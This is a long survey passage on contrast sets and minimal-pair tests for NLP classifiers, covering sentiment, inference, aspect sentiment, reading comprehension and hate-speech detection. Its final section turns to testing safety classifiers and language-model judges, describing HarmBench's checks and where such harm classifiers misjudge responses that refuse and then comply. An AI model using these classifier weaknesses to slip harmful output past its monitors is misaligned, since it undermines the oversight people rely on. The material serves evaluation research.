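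Published tables often let us calculate the share of pairs with exactly one right answer. It is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, where *a* is the accuracy on the originals, *b* the accuracy on their edits and *c* the consistency. With two labels, this is also the share in which the classifier kept its label when it should have changed it. For the film reviews it is about 22%. For the parser, if we assume that only two attachments are ever plausible, it is 64.7 + 46.0 − 34.6, or about 76%. Gardner and colleagues describe this parser as almost always unable to change its analysis in response to the words after the preposition. "About three-quarters of the time" would be more accurate, but their diagnosis is right, and it would have been difficult to reach from ordinary test scores. The same parser architecture scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where any particular combination of verb, noun and preposition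 is rare.

Consistency also depends on how many members a set has. A BoolQ set contains the original and nearly five edits on average, so random guessing would get every member right about 2% of the time, compared with 25% for a pair. BoolQ's 59.0 is therefore a better result than it looks next to IMDb's 77.8. Consistency figures are only comparable between sets of the same size.

### Which part of the input the edits test

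Most of these edits were not designed to separate one part of an input from another. The IMDb editors changed words throughout a review, and the classifier is meant to use the whole review. The DROP editors changed the question in some examples and the paragraph in others. A system that fails on such a set has missed something that matters, but its score doesn't show which part of the input it neglected.

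In two of the sets, the editors changed only one part of the input. The BoolQ editors changed only the question, and the PERSPECTRUM editors changed only the claim and left the remark alone. For example, "Should we live in space?" became "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?", so a remark about exploration as the next frontier went from supporting the claim to opposing it. A classifier that reads only the remark would have a consistency of 0% on PERSPECTRUM. The fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached 78.8%, so it used the claim in most pairs.

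Neither set tests whether a classifier uses the part of the input that stays fixed. Suppose a classifier ignores the remark, predicts a stance from the claim's topic, and reverses that prediction when the claim contains a word like "drop" or "banned". It would get both versions right whenever its first prediction was right. A researcher would have to edit the remarks as well to detect this.

### Rewriting the premise under a fixed hypothesis

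Srikanth and Rudinger built their set to test whether classifiers trained on both sentences neglect the premise, since classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on SNLI. They fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the full pairs and a second copy on the hypotheses alone. The full-input classifier labelled 91% of the SNLI test set correctly and the hypothesis-only one 70%. The full-input classifier was also more confident in the correct label, which suggests that the premise helps it but does not show what happens when the premise and the cues in the hypothesis support different labels.

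To create that conflict, they kept the hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that a different label was correct. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label is entailment. They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes from one SNLI label to another, 300 in all.

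Another 300 came from a related task called defeasible inference, in which a third sentence, the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and the classifier has to decide which. If the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the update that he is browsing a menu weakens the hypothesis. In this half of the set, Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis and kept the premise and the update. For example, the update "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the hypothesis that a concert is taking place at night, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is taking place during the day.

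They chose originals that would make the test demanding. An example qualified only if it had been labelled correctly by either the hypothesis-only classifier or a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and short phrases present but does not represent how the two sentences relate. These examples are the most likely to contain a usable cue. If the hypothesis-only classifier was right about the original, it must be wrong about the edited version. This is not guaranteed for examples that qualified only through the bag-of-words classifier, so the set is slightly less strict than one that excluded them.

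One of the two researchers wrote each edit, and the other labelled it without seeing the old or the intended label. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa was 0.78 for the SNLI half and 0.76 for the other half. The new labels are evenly balanced, so chance agreement is one third for SNLI and one half for the other, which puts raw agreement at about 85% and 88%. The second researcher therefore disagreed with the intended label on roughly one item in seven for SNLI and one in eight for the other half. A classifier can't be expected to match the intended labels much more often than the second researcher did.

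The full-input classifier's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was as follows.

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On the defeasible-inference half, the classifier scored 76% when a weakener became a strengthener and 75% in the other direction. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that such classifiers use the premise and can override strong cues in the hypothesis.

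This is a fair reading of most of the table, but their summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is inaccurate, because one cell is 42% (21 of 50 items). In most of that cell's failures, the classifier still answered "neutral", as a classifier guided by the hypothesis would. It had no general difficulty recognising entailment, since it scored 90% on entailment items whose original label was contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found that hypotheses written to be neutral tend to contain an added purpose or detail, and this cue may be especially hard to override. It may also be hard to write a premise that fully supports every added detail, in which case some of the intended labels are doubtful. Srikanth and Rudinger report agreement only for each half as a whole, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

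The average accuracy over the six cells is 73%, 18 points below the ordinary SNLI accuracy of 91%. That drop is as large as those Gardner and colleagues found on most of their datasets. The accuracies in the table are the best of five training runs. The 73% average is far better than a classifier without the premise could do on these items, but clearly below the 85% on which two careful readers agreed.

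As a control, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the bag-of-words classifier on the edited examples, with both sentences as input. It scored 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other, so the new words did not by themselves reveal the new label. But the scores are so far below chance partly because of how the items were selected. Many were included because this same classifier had labelled the original correctly, so it is wrong whenever it keeps that label after the edit. The control also does not test whether a classifier could succeed by comparing the two sentences word by word, which a bag-of-words classifier cannot do. An editor who wants a premise to support a hypothesis will tend to add similar content, and a word-by-word comparison could exploit that.

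The choice of which sentence to edit affects what a contrast set can test. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes a much larger SNLI set of 3,000 items, for which the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the hypotheses and people checked a tenth of the results. Such a set is cheap to make, but it cannot show that a classifier relies on the premise, as the 300 edited premises can. A writer who turns a hypothesis into a contradiction may well add a negation, as SNLI's crowd workers did, and a classifier that ignores the premise can then predict the new label from the negation.

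### Why segment swaps gave a less favourable picture

Elazar and colleagues replaced premises at random in the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test and reached a less favourable conclusion than Srikanth and Rudinger, finding that whether a classifier uses the premise depends on the dataset and the model. They also tested RoBERTa-base, which changed its label after 73.4% of the swaps on MultiNLI. A swap is supposed to make "neutral" correct, so the matching cells in the table above are the two in which entailment or contradiction became neutral, at 76% and 78%. The results are similar, but Srikanth and Rudinger took theirs as proof that the classifier uses the premise, while Elazar and colleagues took theirs as a sign that it often does not.

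The swap test should have been easier, though. A random premise is about something else entirely, while an edited premise still describes much the same scene. The flip rate also counts any new label as a success, while accuracy counts only the correct one. The choice of items should favour the swap test too, because Srikanth and Rudinger sought out examples with strong cues, while Elazar and colleagues used every example that the classifier did not label neutral. Even so, the classifier trained on MultiNLI did slightly worse on the swap test.

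That leaves the training data as the most likely explanation. In the swap study, RoBERTa-base changed its label in more than 99% of cases on RTE and WANLI, so the same architecture can attend to the premise almost perfectly or rather poorly, depending on its training data. The length of training also differed, with two passes over the data in one study and ten in the other, and neither study isolates its effect. The two tests can't be compared on SNLI, because a randomly chosen premise too often leaves the correct label in doubt. Hand-editing a few hundred MultiNLI premises would show whether the disagreement comes from the dataset or the test.

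### A set for a single phenomenon

A contrast set can also target one narrow distinction. *Contrast Sets for Stativity of English Verbs in Context* (Chen and Palmer, 2022) covers the difference between dynamic verbs, which describe something happening, and stative verbs, which describe how things are. "Mary ran the Buenos Aires Marathon" is dynamic, and "Mary was a participant in the Buenos Aires Marathon" is stative. Many verbs can be either, so a classifier has to take the sentence into account. For example, "show" is stative when a table shows results and dynamic when a teacher shows students how to do something.

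Chen and Palmer took four documents of different genres from an existing corpus and edited the first clause of each sentence just enough to reverse the clause's label, which gave them nearly 300 pairs. Their classifier, a logistic regression on BERT's representation of the clause, was trained on about 42,000 labelled clauses. It classified 79.5% of the original clauses and 52.7% of the edited ones correctly. The first figure is about the rate at which human annotators agree with one another on this task. Chen and Palmer do not report consistency, but it must lie between 32% (the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%) and 53% (the lower accuracy).

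The set was focused enough that they could sort the failures by type of edit. When a verb of thinking or feeling replaced a dynamic verb, as in "the panel said" becoming "the panel believed", the classifier correctly labelled the new clause as stative in only 10 of 55 cases. With forms of "to be", it was correct in 25 of 48. Accuracy fell from 89% to 34% on the news text but did not change on the journal text, though that text had only 19 pairs.

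The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The breakdown by type of edit adds up to 123 correct out of 292 (42%), while the main results table gives 157 out of 298 (53%). Chen and Palmer report no human control on the edited clauses, and annotators agree only about 80% of the time on this task even without the edits. Some of the new labels are also debatable. For example, "blackjack has been a high-profile target" is changed to "has functioned as a high-profile target" and is then labeled dynamic, which not every reader would accept. Such cases could explain some of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain the 45 failures out of 55 with verbs as plainly stative as "believed".

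### Results with current language models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap between original and edited examples is now small for the strongest language models on short, simple pairs, but still wide for small open models. This evidence is limited, and much of it concerns models with a few billion parameters or tasks that only resemble text classification. Some of the original contrast sets are still in use. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a benchmark suite that turns requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests for language models, includes the IMDb contrast set.

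*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can recognise the right translation of a pronoun from the surrounding text. GPT-4o reached 97% when it reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters stayed around 60%. *None of the Others* (2025) edits multiple-choice questions so that "none of the others" becomes the correct choice. Scores fell least for the newest proprietary models and DeepSeek-R1. Size alone does not explain the differences, because scores fell a lot for some large models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest average drop.

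*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the rewritten premises. It keeps the question fixed and adds, removes or overturns one of the facts a model must use to answer it. On 30 items, Qwen3-1.7B got 67% right before the edit and 47% after it. When an edit changed the correct answer to an item the model had initially got right, the model kept its old answer 60% of the time. It handled every edit that added support for a conclusion, but failed on every edit that removed the support or introduced a fact against the conclusion. The larger Qwen3-4B did no better at revising. Phi-4-mini, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, went from 95% to 85%, a difference of two answers on 20 items.

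These models had answered the unedited version earlier in the same conversation, so a wrong answer may come from a tendency to repeat the previous answer rather than from a failure to use the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger's classifier received each version separately. Running Dhanda's items in separate conversations would distinguish these two causes.

Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could write label-changing edits, because in most cases it would already need to be able to perform the task. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) addresses this for logic problems by using a solver. The method translates a problem into formal logic, changes one operator, such as "or" to "and", and uses the solver to compute the new answer. A language model then rewrites only the affected sentence. After testing open models with up to 27 billion parameters, the researchers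 suspected that the models partly rely on previously learned answers. When edits left the correct answer unchanged, total accuracy hardly moved, but individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. Consistency captures this instability, which is lost when results are averaged into an accuracy score.

The one perfect score needs serious qualification because the test pairs were generated from templates. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies the detection of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, using 163 pairs. In one example, "She was called [slur]" counts as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" does not. The best of five simple classifiers reached 85% accuracy and 71% consistency. Two others had the same accuracy of 76.7% but consistencies of 62.6% and 52.8%. A leading language model got everything right.

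That model was also the project's authoring model, so Yadav and Bhardwaj call its score an optimistic ceiling. Yet they also count its agreement with the labels as independent validation, and the agreement isn't independent if the model already knew the design of the set. At least one kind of label needs a second opinion, since "She was called [slur]" could be a victim's report. The language model flagged two templates of this type as borderline. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) raises the general problem that the models checking the labels belong to the same family as the models being tested.

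Scoring choices can hide a gap or exaggerate one. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports a Spanish test set in which an edit made 717 true claims false and left another 15,059 false claims false. Accuracy over the whole set mostly reflects the second group. The base model gave a usable answer for only 175 of the 717 claims. It was right on 74% of those 175, but its accuracy on all 717 is 18% if unusable answers count as errors. A fine-tuned version reached 97% under either scoring rule.

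Once a model scores this high, errors in the answer key begin to matter. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) regraded GPT-5.5 on 4,861 items after lexicographers had corrected the key. The new key changed 190 of the model's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, which raised its score by almost four points without any change to the model. Gardner and colleagues agreed with only about 94% of the labels on their film reviews, both original and edited. A language model that scores 94% on that set may have no room left to improve, and the only way to find out is to read through its remaining errors one by one.

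## Setting the target segment against the text around it

Some tests make the surrounding text favour the wrong label. In a review that praises the burgers and complains about everything else, a classifier that judges the whole review will tend to answer "negative" when asked about the burgers. Xing and colleagues used this idea to build the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) from laptop and restaurant reviews.

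### Why the original reviews could not show the fault

Each item in the original test sets pairs a review sentence with one aspect, which is something the reviewer comments on, such as the food or the battery. The label gives the sentiment toward that aspect as positive, negative or neutral. All the aspects in the sentence share one sentiment in 83.9% of laptop items and 79.6% of restaurant items, so a classifier can judge the wrong aspect in these items and still be right. These percentages include items whose sentence mentions only one aspect, which account for at least 224 of the 638 laptop items.

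Xing and colleagues trained a control classifier, BERT-Sent, which receives the sentence but not the aspect to be judged. On the ordinary tests, it labelled 73.0% of the laptop items and 80.6% of the restaurant items correctly. A BERT classifier that also received the aspect scored 77.6% and 83.0%, less than five points higher in each case.

In only 59 laptop items and 122 restaurant items from the original reviews, the sentiment towards the target aspect differs from the sentiment towards every other aspect. The most accurate of the nine classifiers tested was BERT-PT, a BERT with extra training on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Its accuracy was 78.5% on all the laptop items but 59.3% on the conflicting ones. For restaurants, the figures were 86.7% and 63.9%. Xing and colleagues edited the reviews to get more conflicting items.

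### Three edits made by a program

The table shows the edits for the target "burgers", with the number of items of each kind.

| Version | Example | Correct label | Laptop items | Restaurant items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" | positive | 638 | 1,120 |
| Target reversed | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" | negative | 466 | 846 |
| Non-targets reversed | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" | positive | 135 | 444 |
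| Opposing aspects added | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" | positive | 638 | 1,120 |

To reverse the target, the program uses existing annotations of the opinion words for each aspect. It looks up their antonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds a negation, so "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally".

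The non-target edit uses the same method on every other aspect that shares the target's sentiment. It strengthens the wording of aspects that already have the opposite sentiment, for example by changing "poor" to "extremely poor". For the third edit, the program collects short phrases from the whole dataset, such as "service is severely slow", and appends one to three whose sentiment differs from the target's.

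Phrases can be appended to any review, but the reversals need marked opinion words. Reversing the non-targets also requires at least two aspects with separate opinion words, so only 135 laptop items qualified. The program cannot reverse some opinions, such as "a 2-hour wait", which is a complaint but contains no word with a useful antonym.

Two native speakers then checked whether each sentence was fluent and whether each aspect had the intended sentiment. They judged 92% of the items fluent and 94% to 95% correct in sentiment, and annotators fixed the rest with small edits. Typical errors were ungrammatical negations and wrong antonyms, such as changing a laptop's weight from "light" to "dark".

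The acceptance rates overstate how well the program did, because they cover the whole test set, including the unedited originals. If the judges accepted all the originals, they rejected about 11% to 12% of the program's sentences for fluency and 7% to 9% for sentiment. The repairs should have kept these errors from affecting the results, but anyone who uses the same program without the check would have a wrong or doubtful label on roughly one edited item in twelve.

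### What each edit detects

The next table gives percent accuracy on the laptop reviews before and after each edit. The starting figures differ between columns because each edit applies to a different subset. MemNet is a neural network from 2016 that takes the aspect as input.

| Classifier | Target reversed | Non-targets reversed | Opposing aspects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Sent (not told the aspect) | 78.76 → 59.44 | 88.15 → 42.22 | 73.04 → 34.64 |
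| MemNet | 72.10 → 28.33 | 82.22 → 79.26 | 64.42 → 56.58 |
| BERT | 83.05 → 65.02 | 93.33 → 71.85 | 77.59 → 71.00 |
| BERT-PT | 82.40 → 60.09 | 93.33 → 83.70 | 78.53 → 75.71 |

BERT-Sent and MemNet fail in opposite ways. MemNet's accuracy hardly changes when the other aspects turn negative, but it drops to 28% when the opinion about the target changes. MemNet fails to react to the words that should decide the label, possibly because the word representations of that period tended to place antonyms close together, giving "tasty" and "terrible" similar representations. BERT-Sent reacts to opinion words wherever they occur, so it loses more than half its accuracy when the opinions about other aspects change.

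A single overall score would hide this difference. BERT-Sent and MemNet score almost the same, 17.4% and 16.9%, on Xing and colleagues' main measure, which is the share of reviews for which a classifier gets every version right.

BERT falls between the two. When the non-targets are reversed, it gets 97 of the 135 items right, down from 126, so the other aspects do influence it. But BERT-Sent drops more than twice as far on the same items, from 119 to 57. Without the control, it would be hard to tell whether BERT's drop of 21 percentage points meant that it ignored the aspect or only that it sometimes mixed aspects up.

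BERT-Sent still gets 42% of these items right because a typical edited sentence contains one compliment and one complaint, so a classifier that gives a single label will sometimes be right by luck. Most of these lucky answers disappeared when Xing and colleagues strengthened the conflict by both reversing the non-targets and adding opposing aspects. BERT-Sent's accuracy fell to 11.9%, while BERT kept 68.2% and BERT-PT 78.5%. The combined edit therefore distinguishes much more sharply than either edit alone between a classifier that uses the aspect and one that doesn't.

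Reversing the opinion about the target gives only limited evidence of whether a classifier relies on the target. On the laptop reviews, BERT-PT, the best classifier, scored 60.1% after this edit, while BERT-Sent, which is not given the target, scored 59.4%. The scores are probably close because 224 of the 466 items mention only one aspect. Reversing the opinion about that aspect reverses the sentiment of the whole sentence, so a classifier can predict the new label without being given the target. In the restaurant set, where 263 of the 846 items mention only one aspect, BERT-PT scored 72.8% and BERT-Sent 44.8%.

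To label a reversed target correctly, a classifier has to both understand the new wording and connect it to the right aspect. A classifier that handles negation badly will fail on "does not change seasonally" even if it relies on the right words. Reviews with a single aspect could separate the two causes of failure, since they contain no other opinion that the classifier could use by mistake. Xing and colleagues do not report results by number of aspects, so the cause of BERT-PT's 22-point drop on reversed laptop targets remains unclear.

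They also used the set to compare designs. Among the older networks, the two that represent the aspect's position in the sentence scored highest overall. CapsBERT, which adds a more elaborate network on top of BERT, scored 25.9% on laptops, compared with 50.9% for plain BERT. Its accuracy with reversed non-targets was 49.6%, close to that of BERT-Sent, which suggests that CapsBERT had largely become a sentence classifier. It did about as well as BERT on restaurant reviews, for which its designers had tuned part of it by hand.

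### How much of the drop is arithmetic

The abstract reports that accuracy drops by up to 69.73 points. The largest drop was for BERT-Sent on the restaurant reviews, where accuracy fell from 80.6% to 10.9%. BERT-Sent is not given the aspect as input, so its result shows that the test detects such a classifier, but not how classifiers meant for the task perform. The score of BERT-PT, which is meant for the task, fell by 25.2 points on laptops and 27.4 on restaurants.

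Even these drops compare two different quantities. The score before the edits is ordinary accuracy, while the score afterwards, the Aspect Robustness Score, counts a review only if the classifier labels the original and every edited version correctly. It works like contrast consistency, except that most of the edits preserve the correct label. If a classifier is right on 85% of items of every kind and its errors are independent, it will get all four versions of a review right with probability 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Its score would drop by 33 points even though the edits had not made it less accurate.

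The laptop reviews average about three versions each, since many do not qualify for every edit. If a classifier were right on 85% of versions and its errors were independent, it would get all three versions right for about 61% of reviews (0.85³). Real errors cluster in the same difficult reviews, so the drop from 85% is smaller, but some drop is certain unless the errors all fall on the same reviews.

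The results for the separate edits allow a fairer comparison. When they are weighted by the number of items, BERT-PT's accuracy on the laptop reviews falls from 81.6% before the edits to 70.7% after them. This 11-point drop is less than half the headline drop of 25 points.

Later studies that score each item separately also find smaller drops. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, report that BERT fell from 75.1% on the original laptop set to 63.7% on ARTS, and BERT-PT from 80.3% to 71.8%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with markers around the aspect in the sentence, and its accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 75.9%. A BERT whose input did not mark the aspect fell from 75.4% to 54.9%, so the test still separates the two kinds of classifier when items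 are scored separately.

These averages are biased in the other direction because about a third of the laptop items in ARTS are unedited originals. Excluding the originals from Bi and colleagues' figure gives BERT an accuracy of about 58% on the edited items.

Scoring a classifier by whether it gets every version right still makes sense if it is supposed to respond to one aspect and ignore the others. The score is easier to interpret when compared with another classifier's score on the same sets than with ordinary accuracy. For instance, BERT-PT scores 53.3% on laptops, far above BERT-Sent's 17.4%.

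### Training on the edits

Xing and colleagues then applied the three edits to the training data and retrained the classifiers on the original and edited reviews together. For restaurants, they also trained on MAMS, a set of unedited restaurant reviews in which every sentence contains at least two aspects with different sentiments. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which each classifier got every version right.

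| Classifier | Laptop: original training | Laptop: with edited reviews | Restaurant: original training | Restaurant: trained on MAMS | Restaurant: with edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Sent | 17.4 | 53.9 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 45.8 |
| BERT | 50.9 | 65.7 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| BERT-PT | 53.3 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 74.6 |

The large gains from training on edited reviews don't show that a model has learned to read the right aspect. BERT-Sent gained the most, and it cannot have learned this because its input doesn't specify the aspect. After retraining, its laptop score was slightly higher than BERT-PT's had been before retraining.

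The classifier must have learned regularities in how the program edits reviews. For example, the phrases that the program appends always disagree with the target, so if a review ends with "but" and a string of complaints from elsewhere in the dataset, the correct label is unlikely to be "negative". A classifier can exploit this pattern without knowing what the question is about. Doing so raises its test score because the program creates the same pattern in the training and test sets.

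BERT and BERT-PT could learn the same regularities, so it is unclear how much of their gain of 13 to 20 points comes from reading the aspect better. The same problem arose when Elazar and colleagues retrained a classifier on randomly swapped premises and tested it on more swapped premises.

Training on MAMS raises scores less than training on edited reviews, but it gives better evidence that the classifier relies on the target segment. After training on MAMS, BERT improved by 8 points on the edited restaurant reviews, while BERT-Sent improved by only 2. BERT could not have learned the editing pattern from MAMS, because no program had edited its reviews. Xing and colleagues suggest that training on edited reviews raises scores more because those reviews cover the possible changes more fully. The BERT-Sent results suggest that at least part of the difference comes from models learning the editing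 pattern.

MAMS also shows that the problem lies as much in the data as in the testing method. When reviews express conflicting sentiments about different aspects, ordinary accuracy can reveal whether a classifier uses the aspect. After training on MAMS, BERT-Sent reached only 49.3% accuracy on the ordinary MAMS test set, compared with 84.5% for BERT.

### Newer models on conflicting aspects

*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) applied the three edits to prompted language models. With three worked examples in the prompt, reversing the non-targets in laptop reviews lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, from 85.1% to 55.6%, and reversing the target lowered it from 86.0% to 59.1%. When the program added opposing aspects, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.9% to 88.7%.

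This combination is odd because, if other opinions distracted the model so badly, appending up to three of them should also have hurt its performance. Appended phrases may be easier to ignore, but faulty items may also have contributed. The items came from *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit that generates the edits anew, so they don't include the repairs that Xing and colleagues' annotators made. A fine-tuned BERT that received the aspect scored 51.1% on the toolkit's laptop items with reversed non-targets, compared with 71.9% for BERT on the original ones. The GPT-3.5 results are therefore best compared with other results on the toolkit's items.

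In the most recent test of this kind, *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) changed the opinion about one aspect in a sentence and then had four fine-tuned classifiers label the sentiment towards every aspect in it. The edit changes the correct label for that aspect but not for the others. The classifiers scored between 82.6% and 87.2% on ordinary reviews. After the edit, they changed their label for the edited aspect in only 61.3% to 72.1% of cases, and kept their label for the other aspects in 78.4% to 83.5%. As with BERT-PT on ARTS, the classifiers more often missed a change to the target than were distracted by a change elsewhere.

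Rafiuddin and colleagues' pipeline finds the opinion words, rewrites them, repairs the grammar and then discards candidates that fail a series of automatic checks. The checks matter, because when a model simply rewrote the sentence on request, the sentiment towards the other aspects stayed the same in only 64.2% of the retained edits, compared with 91.1% for the full pipeline. But a sentiment classifier decides whether an edit succeeded, so the filter may remove valid edits that such classifiers misclassify. By this measure, 7.6% of the accepted edits failed to reverse the sentiment towards the target, so some of the tested classifiers' apparent errors may be correct answers.

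Adding these edits to the training data raised performance on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews from 87.2% to 88.4%. The comparison has no counterpart to BERT-Sent, so some of the gain may come from recognising the pipeline's editing style, though the small improvement on ordinary reviews is encouraging.

Recent figures for large language models come mostly from unedited reviews. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) reports 83.4% on laptops and 87.2% on restaurants for GPT-4o, and almost the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's own model, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, reached 87.2% and 91.8%. These are the test sets in which most aspects share one sentiment. All the aspects agree in 83.9% of the laptop items, so a classifier that judged only the sentence as a whole could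 in principle have matched GPT-4o's laptop score. The ordinary test cannot establish whether GPT-4o works that way.

On longer texts, models may have more trouble finding an aspect than judging its sentiment. *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage* (2026) used GPT-4o to identify nine aspects in 200 reviews of a temple in Nepal. Of the aspects GPT-4o reported, 54.8% were also in the human annotation, and it found 52.5% of the aspects in that annotation. When both marked an aspect, their sentiment labels matched in 212 of 267 cases (79.4%).

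None of these 2026 studies tests a current frontier model on conflicting edits. The strongest models probably handle sentences like "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" easily, given how well they do on other short pairs. Neither the results for fine-tuned classifiers nor the ordinary test scores show whether the strongest models can also keep aspects separate in long reviews with many opinions.

### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

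In reading comprehension, the intended segment is the question together with the part of the passage that answers it. Jia and Liang left both unchanged and added a distractor sentence to the end of the passage. A program drafted this sentence by changing key words in the question, making up an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the wording.

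The design resembles the appended aspects in ARTS and, like them, can only detect distraction. At the time of the drop from 75% to 36%, the best system scored 84.7% on the ordinary test and humans scored 91.2%. That small gap had made the systems look much closer to human readers than they were.

Prompted models resisted distractors better than fine-tuned ones even in 2023. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, text-davinci-003 with three worked examples fell from 78% to 58% exact answers when the passage contained a distractor, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa fell from 88% to 42%. A 20-point loss is still substantial, but text-davinci-003 is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

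### Hateful words quoted in order to condemn them

In some tasks, a classifier should let the surrounding text change its answer. For example, a post may quote a hateful statement to reject it. The quotation is the most conspicuous part of the post, but the words around it should decide the label. The intended segment is therefore the quotation together with those words, and a classifier that uses only the quotation has too narrow a focus.

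*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, includes non-hateful cases that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote or refer to hate speech in order to oppose it. Röttger and colleagues defined 29 functionalities, or kinds of content a detector should handle, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organisations. They wrote cases for each and had annotators check them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages and also includes non-hateful cases of this kind.

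*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) explains that all the cases within a functionality have the same correct label. A detector that never labels anything hateful would therefore get every quoted case right. It would fail only on the functionalities that contain real hate speech, so readers need to consider both kinds of result together.

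*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured both errors on hateful or false statements and on the replies people wrote to counter them. One reply reads, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate". The table shows the results for hate speech.

| Detector | Replies wrongly labelled hateful | Hateful statements missed |
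|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective (insult score) | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The insult score from Perspective, a widely used moderation service, looks best if we count only the replies, but that is because it misses most of the hate speech. GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the detectors tested, at 8.9%, though the margin of error is 5 points either way.

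Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether a text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged and 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. They conclude that failing to distinguish use from mention leads to wrong labels. Some replies may instead be hard to understand, which would produce errors on both questions. However, prompts that explained the distinction also reduced the errors, and this supports their explanation.

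These statements and replies are not minimal pairs. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averages 3.4 words, so the two usually differ in length, tone and much of their content. A detector could do well by recognising the polite, explanatory style of a rebuttal without working out what the writer thinks of the quoted words. Yadav and Bhardwaj's Hinglish pairs control the wording much more tightly, since both versions contain the same slur.

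## Tests of safety classifiers, language-model judges and activation probes

Developers of AI systems use text classifiers to check what those systems do. A guard model labels a request or a response as safe or harmful. A judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, often against a rubric (one or more written criteria). Some activation probes check a model's internal states for signs of lying. The inputs to these classifiers include a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), a user's request, the model's response, and sometimes a rule or a rubric. Usually only some of these parts should determine the label, so researchers can test these classifiers with the same deletions, swaps and edits that they apply to reviews and inference pairs.

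### Whether a response carries out a request

HarmBench is a 2024 benchmark of how often language models carry out harmful requests. It relies on a classifier that receives a request and a response and decides whether the response does what the request asked. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, argued that such a classifier should first pass a test on unusual inputs, because researchers who tune their systems against its verdicts may otherwise end up exploiting its errors. Their test has three sets of responses:

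- **Refusal, then compliance.** The response opens by refusing and then carries out the request anyway. The correct answer is yes.
- **Harmless text.** A random response from an ordinary instruction dataset appears next to a harmful request. The correct answer is no.
- **Another request's response.** The response is harmful but carries out a different request. The correct answer is again no.

The last two sets are segment swaps that change the response and keep the request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four idealised classifiers and the five that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

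| Classifier | Refusal, then compliance | Harmless text | Another request's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Idealised:* reads only the request | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| *Idealised:* checks only for an opening refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Idealised:* flags any harmful response | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| *Idealised:* always answers no | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AdvBench (searches for refusal phrases) | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| GPTFuzz (fine-tuned RoBERTa) | 68.9 | 96.3 | 35.2 |
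| Llama Guard | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt from earlier work | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
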